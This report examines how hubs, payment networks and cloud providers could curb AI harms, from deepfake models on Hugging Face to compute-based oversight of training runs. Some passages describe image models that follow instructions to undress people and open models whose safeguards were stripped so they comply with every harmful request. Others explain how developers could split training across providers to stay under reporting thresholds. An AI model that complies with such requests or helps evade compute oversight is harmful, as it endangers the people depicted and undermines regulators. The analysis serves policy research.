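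Most of the models were low-rank adaptations (LoRAs), add-ons that leave the image model's original weights unchanged. Making one could take as few as 20 pictures of the person and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

The researchers hand-labelled 15,349 versions of two popular image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from both hubs. They judged that about 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, 96 per cent of them women.

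| | Civitai | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 10,191 | 5,158 |
| Models of identifiable people | 1,884 | 197 |
| Share | 18% | 4% |

The gap between the shares is probably exaggerated, because the researchers examined all types of model on Hugging Face but only LoRAs, the type people mostly use for this purpose, on Civitai. The count of 197 also excludes models with fewer than 10 downloads a month. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's figure of nearly 35,000 is the sum of that 197 and the Civitai total.

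That figure counts models of real people, not models for making sexual images. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run the models and relied on their names, tags and descriptions. Users had tagged 14.5 per cent of the Civitai models "sexy" but only 0.2 per cent "nude". Those tags may understate the problem, because Civitai's ban on sexual images of real people gave uploaders reason to be discreet. The policy did not clearly ban models for making such images, so an uploader could stay within the rules by choosing modest sample pictures. Hugging Face's written policy was stricter. It forbade any content published without the consent of the people shown, but Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent on any model page they examined.

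Enforcement could start with the most active accounts. One Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had uploaded only one. Banning the most active accounts would therefore remove many models with little effect on anyone else, although some of those users would return under new names.

Civitai banned AI models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment processors, and users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A few accounts appeared to have uploaded much of the collection. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed only some of the models after a journalist sent it the links, and had not banned the accounts. A spokeswoman asked people to report content that broke the rules,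 which leaves detection to outsiders, much as Apple and Google have done with nudify apps.

### What people asked a decoy to do

A hub cannot control a LoRA once someone has downloaded it, but it can control a Space, which runs on the hub's own service. AI Forensics examined Spaces in three ways in the summer of 2026.

**Safeguards.** On 25 June the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of task. They used a language model to read the source code of the nearly 500 that produced images or video. About 15 of these, or 3 per cent, checked the output before showing it, and none checked the user's instruction or photograph.

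**Capability.** Missing filters matter less if the underlying models refuse such requests, so the researchers tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a plain six-word instruction to show her topless, and seven complied. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

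**Demand.** The researchers then published their own image-editing Spaces, which looked functional but answered every request with an error message. The Spaces recorded the requests but not who made them. In a week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A second AI model sorted the submissions, and the researchers checked a sample of its work.

- 73 per cent of the submissions were sexual, or about 790.
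- 83 per cent of the sexual requests, about 655, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. Of these people, 95 per cent were women.
- 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests, about 53, targeted a minor.
- Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6 per cent of the requests.

The 73 per cent is not necessarily a lower bound, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. An unknown Space may attract a larger share of people whom Gemini has refused than a popular one would, since anyone who just wants to remove a background can use Gemini. People who received an error may also have reworded the request and tried again, which would count them twice. And the researchers couldn't tell how many of the photographs showed real people. The experiment still shows that anyone who publishes an unfiltered image editor on Hugging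 Face should expect many requests of this kind, which nobody had measured before.

The audit of safeguards is also limited, because it looked only for filters that a Space's author had written into the code and would miss any built into the model. The test of the nine models partly makes up for this, since most of them had no effective filter of either kind.

### Hugging Face's reply, and the pressure that followed

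The researchers shared their findings with Hugging Face before publishing them on 28 July. The company told WIRED that there was a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards, and that it was working on the problem. It also said it was not technically possible to filter instructions or scan results across the whole platform.

Two days later Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), sent Delangue a letter. She asked what review a Space went through before the public could use it, what exactly made filtering impossible, and how a victim could report a tool. She also asked how many Spaces the company had found that could make such images, and how many it had removed. Those two numbers would be especially useful because, as with the app stores, outsiders can't count what the staff have caught. She set a deadline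 of 20 August.

Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service that handles reports of illegal online content.

Hugging Face's technical objection is partly convincing. Each Space is a separate program, and its author decides how it handles pictures and text, so one filter might not fit them all. But the company can find out what a Space can do without reading every instruction. On 5 August, AI Forensics announced on the project page for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and flags those that can make intimate images of people without their consent. A hub could run such a test before listing an image editor and repeat it at random, as an app store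 could with photo apps. Any Space that failed would stay offline until its author added a filter.

Suitable filters already exist. The few Spaces that checked their generated images mostly used a filter that comes with Stable Diffusion and rejects sexually explicit ones. This filter would also block lawful nudes, including consensual ones, but artists who need those could still download the model and run it themselves.

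European law may settle who has to add the filter. The EU's Digital Omnibus bans AI systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. The ban was due to apply from 2 December 2026. Stan reports the argument that a ban on nudify apps will miss the tools on Hugging Face, which need not be apps. The clause on safeguards seems broad enough to cover a general image editor, but the duty may fall on the Space's author, who could be an anonymous hobbyist. Gorwa and Veale found that the original AI Act had no clear place for hubs. Treating a hub as a distributor of its users' models would conflict with the European rules that protect websites from liability for uploads they don't know to be illegal.

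### The case for open hosting

Open hubs have large benefits that a count of bad models leaves out. In August 2023, one of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face was a speech recogniser that a Brazilian doctoral student had adapted from Facebook's. Without a hub, such a developer would probably have to rent a model from a large company and accept its prices and usage policy. Open hosting therefore helps small firms compete.

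Publishing weights and code also lets outsiders inspect what they are using. Researchers can study a downloaded model's weights for bias or hidden flaws, but not those of a model its developer keeps on its own servers. AI Forensics could measure the lack of safeguards only because the Spaces' developers had published their code. If hubs responded to such criticism by hiding the code, the next audit would be much harder.

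Security researchers make a similar argument. GitHub hosts Metasploit, a collection of known attacks that companies use to test their own defences. In 2021 GitHub removed a researcher's code for attacking Microsoft's email server software, although Microsoft had already fixed the flaws and publishing such code after a fix is normal practice. Researchers protested, and some were suspicious because Microsoft owns GitHub. After consulting its users, GitHub adopted a narrower rule, under which it steps in when someone uses its servers to deliver malicious software during an attack.

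AI models have made that compromise harder to defend. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Some are very capable. Anthropic found that one popular open model exploited known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts and, without its safeguards, complied with every harmful request in a separate test.

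Hugging Face bans models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers, but a model that never refuses requests isn't necessarily designed for that. In October it removed one that its creator had marketed for cyberattacks. A similar model from the same creator, with a less explicit name, stayed online behind a page of conditions. Other developers' models marketed for attacks also stayed online. The company did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated the models differently. If it is judging models by their names, uploaders will learn to choose less explicit ones.

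Supporters of these models point out that a skilled criminal can strip out the safeguards without help. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but sees a difference between someone doing it alone and a large platform offering the result to everybody. He is right about the difference, which matters most for unskilled attackers. Removing the models would deter fewer of the skilled attackers and would inconvenience security workers who want a model that answers questions about attacks.

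The arguments for openness are strongest for general models and research tools. They offer little support for a LoRA of a private person who never agreed to it, and even less for a free service on the hub's own site that generates fake nude images of her. Hugging Face could ban such LoRAs and test for such services without restricting much legitimate research. A shortage of staff was once a fair excuse, but it is less persuasive now that the hub's buyer is Nvidia, one of the world's richest companies.

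General models with dangerous capabilities are a harder case, because the hub can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Removing a LoRA late still protects people whom new users would have targeted, but removing a model that could help someone build a biological weapon may achieve nothing if the wrong person already has it. The hub would have to review such a model before release. Hugging Face couldn't review every model, since its collection has grown from about 300,000 in August 2023 to 2.9 million, an average of roughly 2,400 a day. But few organisations can train a highly capable model from scratch, and the hub could hold back their new releases, and altered versions of them, until someone had tested them. Developers could still publish the files elsewhere, so this would work only if other hubs did the same.

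## Payment networks

Hugging Face gives its models away. Civitai, its smaller rival, also sold memberships and image-generation credits, so it depended on card payments. Payment companies therefore had leverage over Civitai that its critics never had, and used it to push through the 2025 ban on models of real people.

### How a card rule reaches a website

Banks issue cards and open accounts for shops, and Visa and Mastercard connect those banks. When a customer buys a $5 membership from a website, the site passes the card details to its own bank, called the acquiring bank, which sends a request over the network to the bank that issued the card. If the issuing bank approves the payment, the money follows about a day later. Many websites don't deal with an acquiring bank directly but sign up with a payment processor such as Stripe, which has its own agreement with one.

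Visa's rules bind acquiring banks, which open merchant accounts. If a website sells something the rules forbid, Visa can fine its acquiring bank, and the fines rise with each further violation. A bank that won't comply can lose its power to open merchant accounts. Banks therefore include Visa's prohibitions in their contracts with processors, and processors include them in their terms of service for websites, so a website can lose the ability to take card payments even if nobody at Visa knows about it.

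*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes the fees and conditions the payment industry imposes on merchants it considers high-risk, such as online pharmacies and pornography sites. An ordinary shop might pay under 2 per cent of each sale, while a high-risk merchant might pay 10 per cent or more. The payment provider also commonly withholds a tenth of the high-risk merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines.

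Finding a breach is harder than punishing one. A card payment carries the amount, the banks involved and a code for the merchant's line of business, but no description of what the customer bought. To detect breaches, networks depend on complaints and on test purchases, which reveal which bank processes a website's payments.

Processors have a reason to be stricter than the networks require. In 2023 Stripe's standard fee was 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*. That is about 45 cents on a $5 membership, before Stripe pays its own costs. A hypothetical $50,000 fine would equal the fees from more than 110,000 such payments, so a cautious processor would drop a small website long before it was sure that the site had broken a rule.

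### The banks behind the spam

The best evidence that payments can be a narrow chokepoint comes from a study of spam. In 2010 Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories*, collected nearly a billion links from spam emails over three months and studied the sites that sold drugs, replica luxury goods and pirated software. They attempted 120 purchases from these sites. Banks authorised 76, and only 13 acquiring banks handled them. Three banks served the sites behind more than 95 per cent of the spam. That figure measures spam volume, so the three banks' share of sales could have been quite different.

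The banks were also hard to replace. A single registrar had sold almost 40 per cent of the advertised domain names, but a spammer who lost a domain could buy another for about a dollar. A new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange. The researchers kept ordering for four more months, and only one new bank appeared.

Brand owners then began to attack this weak point. They bought goods from the sellers and reported the purchases to the card networks, which traced the acquiring bank and told it to act. McCoy and colleagues placed their own orders with 40 sales operations over two years and also obtained records of many of the complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the reported account disappeared within 30 days. What the seller did next was less encouraging:

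| After an account stopped working | No known complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Seller used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Seller used a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Researchers could not buy from the seller again | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly made sellers change banks. Switching was expensive because a seller could forfeit the money its old bank was holding, often more than $1 million. But the share of sellers who stopped taking the researchers' orders hardly rose after a complaint, and among drug sellers it was slightly lower.

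Pirated software was the exception. For 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints, the researchers could not buy again afterward, compared with 8 of the 44 that drew none. Those numbers are too small to prove much, but sellers' messages support them. One major manufacturer had pursued every operation selling pirated software and reported each new account as it opened. Banks had little reason to accept clients whose accounts would bring a complaint within weeks. "All OEM affiliate programs have closed", a participant wrote on a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for these sellers.

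The surviving sellers adapted. By 2012, about half of the drug sales the researchers tracked carried a false business code, such as cosmetics or groceries, up from roughly a tenth two years earlier. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Two others stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their accounts, because only a brand's owner could complain about copies of it. Some drug sellers demanded identity documents to keep out undercover buyers, but this drove away real customers too. One marketer said only about a tenth of his orders now went through.

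Sellers who turned to Bitcoin or PayPal in 2012 had little success. Nudify sites have done better with cryptocurrency, and their sham flower shops are a newer version of the car rental trick. They also have no opponent like the software manufacturer, which had the money and legal standing to keep complaining. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself may not know which site made it. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and three other payment companies to do their own searches for sellers of deepfake tools, as *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) recounts.

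### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai dealt with an unnamed processor, and the case unfolded over about six months in 2025:

- In April, Civitai banned content showing incest, self-harm, bodily excretions and hypnosis, among other things. It also stopped people earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.
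- On 20 May, the company announced that card payments would stop on 23 May because its processor still considered the site too risky. It planned to accept cryptocurrency within days and bank transfers the week after.
- On 22 May, the processor left a day early and without warning, according to an update to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). The same day, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, including innocent ones.
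- In July, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.
- In October, card payments through Stripe became available on Civitai Green, a separate site without explicit content. The main site went on allowing explicit content.

404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a competitor, also "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models and gave the same reason.

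Payment companies' requirements explain the ban better than the new laws Civitai also cited. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said the company had to finish the work that week. One of the laws, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week, concerns the publication of intimate images, but Civitai's ban covered even a model that produced only portraits of a politician.

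The order of the bans is odd if the aim was to protect people. The bans on incest and hypnosis content came first, although AI-generated images of either need not show a real person. AI models of real women, which people were already using to make fake pornography, at first lost only income and visibility. A processor worried about its reputation might well choose that order, since a shocking category is easier to spot than a model named after a minor Instagram personality.

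Civitai hosted models of real people for years but removed them once its ability to take card payments depended on doing so. By November it was presenting its moderation as a commercial advantage. Its *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) credits those controls with winning Stripe's approval.

### How much of the trade moved elsewhere

Users began archiving Civitai's models before the ban, when the site first said that its payment processor was putting pressure on it. They set up a Discord group to save models, and someone wrote software to copy them to Hugging Face in batches. Many of the copies had names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. A separate website let users look up a deleted Civitai model and follow a link to its copy.

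For *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich had recorded what Civitai hosted, and 404 Media used their list to find the copies on Hugging Face. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and the 5,000 or so on Hugging Face were about a tenth of them. That fraction is an unreliable measure of leakage because the archivists may have saved the most popular models first, and the count leaves out copies on private computers and other sites.

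On the other hand, a model that is hard to find probably attracts fewer new users. In chat groups, one member of the archiving project said that many thousands of models could not be saved, and a prolific maker of fake pornography complained that the removals had affected him (Maiberg, 2025, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). But these are two people's remarks. Nobody has measured how many fake images people made before and after the ban, or how often they downloaded the copies, so it is unclear whether the ban protected anyone.

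Payment pressure worked on Civitai because Civitai needed the money. It does not work on someone who uploads models for free, and Hugging Face's business does not depend on selling access to pictures of celebrities. For the same reason, a card network could do little about a free model that helped someone build a weapon.

### Lawful games on Steam and itch.io

In July 2025, after a campaign by the Australian group Collective Shout, payment companies pressured two computer game stores over the games they carried. Valve, which runs Steam, removed hundreds of games, mostly ones with themes such as incest. Itch.io, a much smaller store popular with students and independent designers, removed some games and stopped showing anything marked as adult or sensitive in its search results.

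The hidden games included some with no sexual content. In an interview for 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, the designer Naomi Clark, who chairs New York University's Game Center, gave the example of *Consume Me*, an award-winning autobiographical game about a teenager's eating disorder. Clark had advised the student who made it, but she accepted that itch.io had little choice but to hide the games. It has a small team, and losing card payments would have endangered the whole shop. Her main complaint was that nobody could tell designers what the rule was.

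Mastercard denied responsibility on 1 August, saying that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game shops, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly and had dealt with the processors and their banks instead. The processors had rejected Valve's policy of selling legal games, and had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that might damage its brand.

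Both accounts could be true. Mastercard wrote a vague rule, the banks and processors guessed what it covered, and Valve removed the games. Each company could say that another had made the decision, so designers whose games were removed had nobody to appeal to. Mastercard could fix much of this by requiring any processor that cites its rules to identify the rule and the offending product, and by confirming or correcting the processor's interpretation when a merchant asks.

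Performers in lawful pornography have complained about payment companies for much longer. In a survey by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, nearly a quarter of adult workers and businesses reported a ban from Stripe, though the association represents people who want the accounts. Stripe's terms barred adult content, yet in 2023 it handled payments for Civitai and for Mage.Space, which reserved sexual images for paying subscribers and where 404 Media easily found fake sexual images of celebrities. This difference in treatment is hard to defend, and it probably comes from how processors screen businesses. A performer who describes her business honestly is rejected immediately, while an image generator looks like any other software company until somebody examines what its customers make.

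### Visa and Pornhub

A lawsuit in California could make it more expensive for a card network to ignore abuse. Serena Fleites says that when she was 14 her boyfriend coerced her into sending him nude videos and then put them on Pornhub. In 2021 she sued Visa and MindGeek, as Pornhub's owner was then called, and 33 other women have joined her. Visa had blocked its cards on MindGeek's sites in December 2020, after *The New York Times* published her story. The plaintiffs say Visa should have acted much sooner.

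A judge let the case against Visa proceed in 2022. In September 2025 Judge Wesley Hsu dismissed every claim against the company, according to Buchalter's *Fleites v. Visa Inc* (2025). The plaintiffs rewrote their complaint, and on 9 July 2026 Hsu ruled that Visa must face one claim under federal trafficking law and one under California's unfair competition law, but permanently dismissed a civil conspiracy claim, Payments Dive reports.

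The trafficking claim survived because the plaintiffs added allegations that Visa gave Pornhub preferential treatment while knowing the site hosted widespread illegal content, according to the Daily Journal. Their lawyer says Visa excused MindGeek from its usual standards because of the number of transactions it generated. On the same day, Hsu dismissed from the case the investment funds that had lent money to MindGeek, according to Law360's *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn*, so the ruling does not expose every company that financed the business. The allegations against Visa remain unproven, since a judge at this stage assumes they are true.

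If the plaintiffs' theory succeeds, networks will have more reason to apply their rules to large merchants as strictly as to small ones. That would be an improvement, since large merchants bring in more fees and can harm more people. But liability that depends on knowledge can also discourage companies from monitoring, as the 1995 Prodigy ruling did with online services.

Liability could also make networks drop lawful businesses. Suppose a legal adult site earns a network $100,000 a year, and the network's lawyers see a 1 per cent chance each year that the site will lead to a $20 million judgment. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, so the network would cut the site off even though the site will almost certainly do nothing wrong. That decision would mostly hurt the site's performers and customers.

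Courts or lawmakers could reduce both problems by making a network liable when it ignores a specific and credible report about a merchant, and by protecting it when it investigates promptly and keeps a lawful merchant. The network would then gain nothing by ignoring such a report and would risk less by serving a legal site. Victims would still need someone to find the merchant and file the report, as the software manufacturer did against the spammers.

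## Cloud and computing providers

A cloud provider can cut a customer off faster than a card network can, because it only has to close an account on its own machines. But it often knows as little about what the customer is doing. Microsoft closed some of an Israeli intelligence unit's accounts in 2025 only after journalists reported what the unit was storing in them.

### What a provider can see

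A company that rents AI chips from a cloud provider usually gets whole machines and installs its own software on them. The provider keeps the machines running, meters their use and bills the customer without needing to open the customer's files.

| What the provider can see | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Who pays | Who owns the customer, and who else uses the account |
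| Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | How efficiently the chips worked |
| Traffic between the chips | Whether they are working on one large job | What the job is for |
| Traffic to and from the internet | Whether outside users are sending requests | What they are asking |

None of this shows whether a model is safe. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments use these companies as regulatory intermediaries. But they accepted that, without access to the customer's code and data, a provider cannot confirm which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. They hope that "confidential computing", which protects data even while a machine is processing it, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

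Providers can see more when they run the model themselves. Questions that a customer sends through Amazon's or Microsoft's AI service pass through the provider's software, which can screen them if the contract allows it.

### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim and colleagues describe four jobs a provider could do. As a securer, it protects the developer's model weights from thieves. Developers already want this and pay for it, so this job requires the least outside pressure. As a record keeper, the provider records who used how much computing power, which could help investigators trace who was behind an attack.

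As a verifier, a provider checks what its customers claim. For example, a developer might tell a regulator that a training run stayed below a legal threshold, and the provider could check that statement against its own usage measurements. As an enforcer, it refuses chips to a developer that lacks a required licence, or shuts down an AI system that is spreading from machine to machine like a computer worm.

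Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and to banks, which keep records and block suspicious transfers. These comparisons support identity checks and record keeping better than enforcement, because an airline can check a name against a list of banned passengers, but nobody can give a cloud provider a list of dangerous models that developers have not finished training.

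The proposal would add to the regulation of AI developers rather than replace it. Heim and colleagues judged all four roles likely to be technically feasible, mostly with data that providers already collect. A trial with real customers might show how often a provider would mistake an ordinary workload for a suspicious one.

### Finding a training run in the bills

The amount of computing in a training run is roughly

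*n* × *t* × *s* × *u*

where *n* is the number of chips, *t* the time in seconds, *s* each chip's top speed and *u* the share of that speed the job achieves. The provider knows the first three from its bills. Suppose a customer rents 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days. Each chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second, so if the job achieves 40 per cent of that speed, the total is about 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶.

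The bill alone gives an upper limit, here 2.6 × 10²⁶. At 20 per cent of top speed, the same rental would fall well below the threshold, so the provider would also need technical data, such as how much electricity the chips drew, to estimate actual use. But the upper limit is enough to rule out nearly every customer. One who rented eight H100s for a month could reach at most about one five-thousandth of the threshold, and the provider could tell this from the bill alone.

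A large total does not prove the customer is training a model, since a popular chatbot also keeps thousands of chips busy. In a typical training run, many chips start together, work at a steady rate for weeks and constantly exchange data. Chips that answer users' questions work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls with the time of day. This distinction has become less reliable because developers now train models partly by having them write huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones. While writing those answers, a model uses chips much as a chatbot does.

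The calculation fails if a customer splits the work between providers. The customer in the example could train for a third of the time with one provider, save the partly trained model, and continue with a second provider and then a third. Each provider would see about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations and have nothing to report. Using all three at once is harder, because connections between different companies' data centres are much slower than those inside one, but training methods that exchange data less often make it possible. A developer could also rent from a single provider under the names of several subsidiaries.

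To catch this, someone would have to add up the totals from every provider and know that the three customers were one company. A know-your-customer check, in which the provider verifies who a customer is and sometimes what it intends to do, would show that they were the same company. Customers could still avoid the scheme by using providers outside it, which is why Heim and colleagues say its success depends on many countries adopting it.

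### The 2024 proposal and what became of it

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and make foreign resellers of their services do the same. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to include those who used computing power on the scale needed for the most advanced models, so that the government could notice domestic dangers.

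The reporting duty came from Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The identity checks rested on an order Trump himself signed in 2021, but the department is not known to have finalized them either.

Similar checks returned through export control, the law that limits what American companies may sell abroad. In January 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which changed how officials review applications to export certain chips. According to the summary *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must now give BIS lists of intended cloud users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or who have parent companies there.

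### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years, renting out a chip did not count as exporting it. BIS took that position on cloud computing in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

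An "interim final" rule, which took effect before the public could comment, narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced*, 2026).

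"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order. The rule therefore affects data centres far too small to train a leading model.

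Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who indirectly owns or controls them, according to the text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule covers later changes of use, so an operator cannot avoid it by taking on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

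The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think buyers are especially likely to pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media companies are exempt too.

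Splitting the work may get around this threshold too. Officials count the computing power at one data centre, or across several that are linked and run as a unit, but do not appear to add up what a customer rents from unrelated companies. A Chinese developer could rent 600 H100s from each of five operators, 3,000 in all, without taking any of them over the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This may be sensible legal advice, but it could also keep more operators below the threshold.

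Ignorance protects operators less than it protected online services after the Prodigy ruling, because US export law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as a form of knowledge. An operator that sees signs of a Chinese parent company and decides not to ask could be liable.

The rule is designed for export control, not safe development. BIS (2026) describes the rule's purpose as stopping companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions on American technology. It would apply to a data centre whose Chinese customers were building harmless translation software, but not to an American developer training a dangerous model in the United States. The government can also use export powers against American developers, as when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but the rule's main provisions do not require anyone to test a model. The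 rule even removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, though the government had already said it would not enforce it.

The records could still help with safety later, because an operator that has traced the ultimate owner of each large customer has done much of the work needed to spot a training run split between subsidiaries. They will contain little about American developers, however, because the rule does not require operators to investigate those developers in the same way.

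### First effects on smaller providers

Bitdeer AI Cloud, a smaller provider, has blocked connections from embargoed countries and tightened its identity reviews for all customers, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (December 2026). The company cited US export controls in general, so the November rule is a likely but unconfirmed cause.

Blocking connections is cheap but inaccurate, because it depends on where a user appears to be, while the rule depends on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters. It would let through a Chinese firm's engineers in Singapore and block a German customer visiting Shanghai. Identity reviews are closer to what the rule requires, but they involve tracing each company's ownership. That work costs a small provider a larger share of its revenue than it costs Amazon, so the rule could send customers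 to the largest providers.

Lenders have also started to police data centres. Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase added terms to a possible loan of up to $6.6 billion that would make Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore company, responsible for following US chip rules. The banks could declare a default if Bridge broke them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). Bridge previously sold computing power to Megaspeed, which the US is investigating over alleged chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

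The banks seem to have drafted these terms before the rule came out, so the terms are not evidence of the rule's effect. The terms could deter a borrower more than a fine would, because a default might force Bridge to repay billions of dollars early. But about a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg that their firms had not changed their terms, so a data-centre operator that disliked the clause might be able to borrow elsewhere.

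### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-known case of a cloud provider enforcing its usage policy against a powerful customer concerns surveillance. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, with *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources said the unit had used the calls to help prepare air strikes. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people at the company and in Israeli intelligence.

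In May of that year, Microsoft said it had looked into its work for the Israeli military and found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged, however, that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. After the August reports, it said that storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians would break its terms of service, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to supervise a new inquiry.

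On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry. Smith said the investigators had examined Microsoft's own records, including accounts and internal messages, without reading the customer's data. They found support for parts of the reporting, such as the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

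Microsoft could therefore use its business records to confirm a suspicion, but those records had not led it to suspect anything. Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian*'s sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. That explains only part of the delay, because a provider can ask its own staff about a sensitive customer without opening the customer's files. The *Guardian* reported that Microsoft engineers had worked closely with the unit to secure its part of the cloud, so some employees may have known more than senior managers did.

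The cut-off covered only particular storage and AI subscriptions, and Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity, continued. It also came too late to stop the unit from moving its data. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first story, and sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services. Moving that much data so quickly is plausible, since a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could carry it in just over a week. Microsoft's inquiry ended in June 2026, ten months after it began.

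The unit probably suffered some disruption and lost the use of Microsoft's AI tools when its access ended, but it probably kept the recordings. A company training a leading AI model would find it much harder to switch providers. It could copy the model's files in hours, but few providers have 30,000 advanced chips idle, and the company might wait months for them. A threat to close an account is therefore most effective against the developers that need the most computing power, if the provider is willing to make it.

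### Rules for models that are already running

Legal thresholds such as Biden's count only the computing used to train a model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari argues that this misses much of what makes a model capable. A result that would take 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the finished model can reason for longer or make many attempts at each problem. A provider that watched only for large training runs would miss the model trained with 10²⁴ operations.

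Checking customers is harder once a model is running than during training. Customers who train models are few and large, and they stay for months. A running model may receive millions of short requests, many from other software, and a malicious user can spread requests over many accounts. Screening requests also invades people's privacy far more than counting the chips a customer uses.

Ansari considers his 20 mechanisms under four possible arrangements: national regulation, agreements between countries, rules set by cloud companies and online marketplaces, and industry self-regulation. He also considers who might cheat. The mechanisms ready for use work only when the company running the model cooperates and its users are not very skilled. A dishonest company could lie about which model it was running or tamper with the technical evidence meant to identify it. Someone who retrains a model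 can remove its internal safeguards, although controls outside the model, such as closing an account, can still work.

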